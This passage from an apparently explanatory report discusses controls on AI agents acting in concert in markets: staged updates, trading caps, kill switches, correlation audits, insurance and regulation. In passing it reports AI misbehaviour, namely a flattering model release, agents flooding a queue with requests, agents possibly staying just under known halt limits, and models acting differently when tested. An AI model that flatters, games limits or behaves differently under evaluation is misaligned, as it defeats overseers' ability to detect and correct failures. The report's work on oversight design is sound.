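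Slow sellers are also easy to exploit. In October 1987, traders who knew that portfolio insurers were behind on their sales sold ahead of them. Varied thresholds raise a fairness problem, because two clients with the same risk tolerance would get different protection. One of them would do worse in any given crisis, and an adviser would have to explain why.

The same idea works outside finance. If 1,000 agents lose their connection to a booking site and all try again after exactly ten seconds, the site gets 1,000 requests at once. If each agent instead waits a random time of up to 100 seconds, the site gets about ten requests a second.

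### Updates in stages

A provider can release a new version to 1 percent of its customers, check for problems, and then release it to the rest. If CrowdStrike had done this in July 2024, its faulty update might have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million before the company withdrew it.

Staged release works only if someone can recognise the fault. A small group of users tried the flattering version of GPT-4o before its general release, and they liked it. Some harms also arise only at large scale. If five of the five hundred cafés in the earlier example get a new purchasing agent that hoards coffee, the wholesaler hardly notices.

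A half-finished update can be dangerous. Knight Capital's disaster began when the firm installed new software on only seven of its eight servers. Old and new versions therefore need to be able to work side by side during an update. Some updates also need to be installed quickly. Breeden (2026) of the Bank of England warned in *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers, that attackers can study a published security fix to find the flaw it repairs, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

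At present, providers mostly decide how quickly customers move to a new model. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members from banks, technology companies and universities raised concerns that suppliers often change their models at short notice and that customers have little control over this. The members spoke for themselves rather than for the Bank. A contract could give a bank the right to keep the old version for a month while it tests the new one. But much of the benefit would be lost if all the banks waited the month and then switched on the same day.

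### Limits on total activity

The participation breaker in the simulation caps the agents' combined daily trading. In the version shown in the table, if their trading passes 20 percent of a share's normal volume, they may trade only 10 percent. Unlike a market-wide halt, the breaker lets everyone else keep trading.

The strictest cap tested cut tail selling by 59 percent, but it was active on 54 percent of days, so it was a routine restriction rather than an emergency measure. The cap in the table was active on about 15 percent of days when used alone, and on only 0.7 percent when agents also varied their settings and traded slowly. A cap therefore seems most useful as a backup to other remedies.

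The simulated agents never try to sell before the cap takes effect. Real agents might if they expected the cap, as investors may do before a market halt. The cap would also make clients of AI agents wait while people who trade by hand sold first.

Where agents compete for something other than buyers, a small fee could replace a cap. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest tiny taxes on exchanges between agents, modelled on proposals to tax financial transactions, though they acknowledge that such taxes have drawbacks. In Anthropic's queue experiment, agents made 2.4 million free requests to win 117 turns. A fee of a hundredth of a cent per request would have cost them $240, or about $2 per turn. That would discourage an agent with a trivial job, but one with a valuable job would pay, and the fee would also fall on useful requests.

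### Halts, and who holds the switch

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind also propose circuit breakers for networks of agents. A breaker might trip when transactions between agents suddenly rise, or when a group of agents takes over an unusual share of computing power. The first response would be narrow, such as limiting how often particular agents may use a service. The last resort would be to pause all non-essential activity until someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

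Stopping an agent safely is harder than stopping a trade. An agent may have withdrawn money from one account but not yet paid it into another, or passed parts of its job to other agents that keep running. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want systems that track delegated tasks, along with procedures for resuming work if the halt was a mistake.

Any halt also needs someone to operate it, and each candidate sees a different part of the problem.

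| Who holds the switch | What they can observe | What they can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The business using the agent | Its own agent's actions and losses | That agent | Can't see what other agents are doing |
| The platform where agents act | All activity on its own service | Access to that service | Agents may move elsewhere |
| The model's provider | Traffic from all its customers, often without its purpose | Every agent on its models | Stops vital and harmless work too |
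| A public authority | Whatever firms report | Whatever the law allows | Slow, unless the halt is automatic |

The platform that agents use is the closest equivalent of a stock exchange, and is probably the best place to halt them first. In 2010, the Chicago exchange used its own order data to decide when to pause E-mini trading, without knowing who was selling or why. A booking site could limit agents when its servers are close to capacity. A halt by the model provider makes more sense when the model is faulty, because no single platform can contain the damage.

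A provider that halts its model causes the same disruption as an outage, including the rush to backup providers. Members of the AI Consortium gave the example of a kill switch that blocks payments across the financial system by shutting down one system.

If everyone relied on one switch, it would become a new shared point of failure. An attacker could stop thousands of businesses by setting it off, and a faulty update could do the same by accident. Even a very good detector would raise many false alarms, because real cascades are rare. Suppose cascades occur on one day in 1,000, and the detector catches 99 percent of them but also goes off on 1 percent of ordinary days. It would then cause about ten unnecessary halts for each justified one.

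For this reason, several narrow switches are safer than a single broad one, though they may be too slow for a failure that spreads across services. Stock exchanges publish the thresholds for their trading halts so that investors can plan, and businesses that depend on agents would also need to know what causes a halt to prepare for one. But agents might learn to stay just below known limits, so Tomašev and colleagues would keep the details of monitoring secret from them.

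### Working without AI

A business can keep staff or simple software ready to take over when its agents stop. People would rarely keep up with the agents' workload, as market makers found when they switched to manual trading in the flash crash. If an office's agents process 5,000 invoices a day and its staff can handle 1,000, a three-day halt leaves 12,000 invoices waiting. The office needs a list of which payments matter most, and people who still remember how to make them.

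There is little evidence for this remedy. Breeden asked whether important financial firms should have to keep completely separate backup systems or be able to rebuild their main systems from nothing. She also mentioned Ukraine's Power Banking programme, launched in 2022, as a model for letting one institution take over another's basic functions. She was discussing cyberattacks, but a bank that lost its AI agents would need something similar.

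A fallback can also cause the crowding it was meant to prevent. If every investment agent is set to sell everything and hold cash when its model fails, one provider's outage could cause a crash. Keeping existing positions is safer for the market, though not always for the client. Whatever the default is, someone needs to check what would happen if every agent used it on the same day.

### Measuring the crowd

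A correlation audit tests many agents together to measure how often they make the same mistake. It should test the agents as businesses run them, with their own instructions, tools and data, and record their actions as well as their answers. Suppose 100 employers' hiring agents each wrongly reject 5 percent of good applicants. If their errors were independent, almost nobody would be rejected by all 100. If an audit sent the same 1,000 good applications to every agent and found that all 100 agents rejected the same 30 people, it would reveal a problem that no employer could see alone. Auditors would have to repeat the test after major model updates, which providers can make at any time.

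Investment platforms could do something similar with actual trades, without showing one another their clients' data. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* describes how. Each platform scales its clients' net trades so that a typical trade counts as 1, with a plus sign for purchases and a minus sign for sales, and adds them up. The platforms then combine their totals by a method called secure aggregation, which reveals only the overall sum, S. For N clients, the effective number of independent agents is

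effective number = N² / average of S²

With 10,000 independent clients, purchases and sales mostly cancel, so S is typically about 100 in either direction. Its square averages 10,000, and the effective number is 10,000. If S is instead typically 5,000, its square averages 25 million, and the effective number is 4.

Random noise added to the sum hides any one client's trades. The analysts know how large the noise typically is, so they can subtract its average effect. In the simulation with 100,000 clients, the strictest privacy setting caused a typical error of only 0.2 percent, because the noise averages out over several years of data. A breaker has to act on a single day's figure, and one that relied on the noisy sum tripped on an extra 23 percent of days. With a million clients, the extra trips disappeared.

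Knowing how alike agents are doesn't tell a supervisor how much they will sell. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* therefore proposes a fragility index built from trades and prices:

index = impact factor × daily volatility × √(typical net trade by agents) / (1 − g)

The impact factor measures how far prices move for a given trade, and g is the feedback strength. In 240 simulated economies with randomly chosen features, the index from the first half of each run explained 56 percent of the variation in tail selling in the second half. The correlation between agents' views explained 12 percent, and the concentration of providers explained none of it. The index explained just as much without g, because feedback was weak in most of these economies. The formula came from the same simulation that produced all 240 economies, so it still needs to be tested on real data.

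Joint stress tests could reveal reactions that ordinary trading doesn't show. Suppose the organisers tell ten funds that shares have fallen 5 percent, and each says it would sell $1 billion. The organisers calculate how far $10 billion of sales would lower prices, announce the new prices and ask again. Breeden said the Bank of England already runs such exercises, in which participants learn of one another's actions over several rounds. With AI agents, the organisers could run the software hundreds of times instead of asking managers to guess. But Breeden also cited evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use, which could make the agents look safer than they are.

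### Regulators

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden suggested using joint simulations to explore whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Project Logos is one of the first steps. She also asked whether agents' goals could include public aims such as financial stability. That would be hard to achieve voluntarily, since an agent that held back in a crisis to protect the market would get a worse price for its client than one that didn't.

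She considered it unrealistic to have a person approve everything an agent does. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, takes a middle course in its June 2026 draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The draft lists kinds of human oversight ranging from approving each decision to stepping in only when something looks wrong. It uses "kill switch" to mean anything from a complete shutdown to a gradual return to human operation. It also suggests a second approval for large payments, limits on which systems an agent may use, and tests of how agents interact.

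The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October. The guidance calls for closer human oversight where risks are higher and for clear rules on when an agent must seek approval, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. The FSB dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warned instead that agents don't reason like people.

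These measures mostly concern one firm at a time. An approval rule for payments above $1 million would stop one agent from sending $5 million by mistake, but not 5,000 agents from each withdrawing $1,000 from the same bank. Approval requests could also overwhelm the people who handle them. If ten people share 5,000 requests in an hour, each person has about seven seconds per decision.

### Insurers

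An insurer that can handle a thousand separate claims spread over ten years could be ruined if they all came on one day, a danger the industry calls accumulation risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), reports that three model providers are behind more than 80 percent of deployments. Yet most insurance for AI agents is "silent", meaning that older policies cover the agents' mistakes without mentioning them or charging for them.

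Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers track how many of their customers depend on each provider, model possible catastrophes and charge for the shared risk. A business that used a less common model or had a tested fallback might then pay a lower premium. This would give businesses a financial reason, which they otherwise lack, to consider how many others use the same model.

For now, insurers are more likely to refuse the risk. Some have begun to exclude AI losses from their policies, and Trout and colleagues advise excluding failures of model providers until insurers can price them. These exclusions protect insurers but leave their customers without cover for an event that would hit them all at once. If insurers withdrew cover together after a disaster, they would make it worse, as market makers do when they leave during a crash. For the largest losses, Trout and colleagues suggest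 a fund owned jointly by AI developers, bonds that pay out after a catastrophe, and government support. Several members of the group work for insurers or brokers, which could gain from a larger market for AI insurance.

### Separate economies for agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes designing the markets where agents trade. In its "sandbox economy", agents would trade in linked digital markets with controlled connections to the human economy. They might use their own currency, which people could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision. A crash among agents could then reach people's savings only through a few controlled connections.

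A sealed agent economy would be useless, because a traveller needs an agent that can book a real hotel. But every connection that makes agents useful also lets their failures spread outside. Separation also requires every company to take part. If nine travel companies keep their agents inside and a tenth lets its agents deal directly with hotels, the tenth may win the others' customers. Tomašev and colleagues therefore regard separation as a collective action problem, and expect agents to join the existing economy unless people make a deliberate effort to prevent it. Their proposals are designs for a future network and have not been tested on a large scale.

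### The case against new rules

The strongest objection to new rules for agents is that existing rules already impose many duties. Brokers must check orders before sending them, European trading firms must be able to cancel all their orders at once, and banks must plan for the failure of important suppliers. Some members of the AI Consortium questioned whether AI trading creates any risks that older trading algorithms don't. Others replied that AI is less predictable and operates on a larger scale.

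New rules could also slow useful work. The trade association GFMA (2026) asked the FSB to keep its guidance flexible and technology-neutral, and not to turn examples of good practice into detailed requirements. It welcomed the FSB's recognition that failing to adopt AI also carries risks. A bank that delayed an AI fraud detector to satisfy a new rule might lose more to fraud than the rule saved. Safety checks cost money and take time, so firms that run them could lose business to firms that skip them unless the rules applied to both.

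The FSB's draft practices avoid much of this cost because they are voluntary and lighter for small firms, but voluntary guidance can't make rivals share data or vary their rules. The law firm Orrick (2026) noted that the FSB did not design the practices for risks from the most advanced AI models, although some would help with them.

Existing duties leave a gap because they apply only to each firm's own conduct. A broker's credit limit blocks one oversized order but lets a thousand normal orders through, and no bank has to know how many others use the same model in the same way. Requiring large platforms to contribute to a pooled measure of agents' activity would be a modest first step toward filling that gap. The measure would cost something to run, but a false alarm from it wouldn't stop anyone's payments, as one from a kill switch would.
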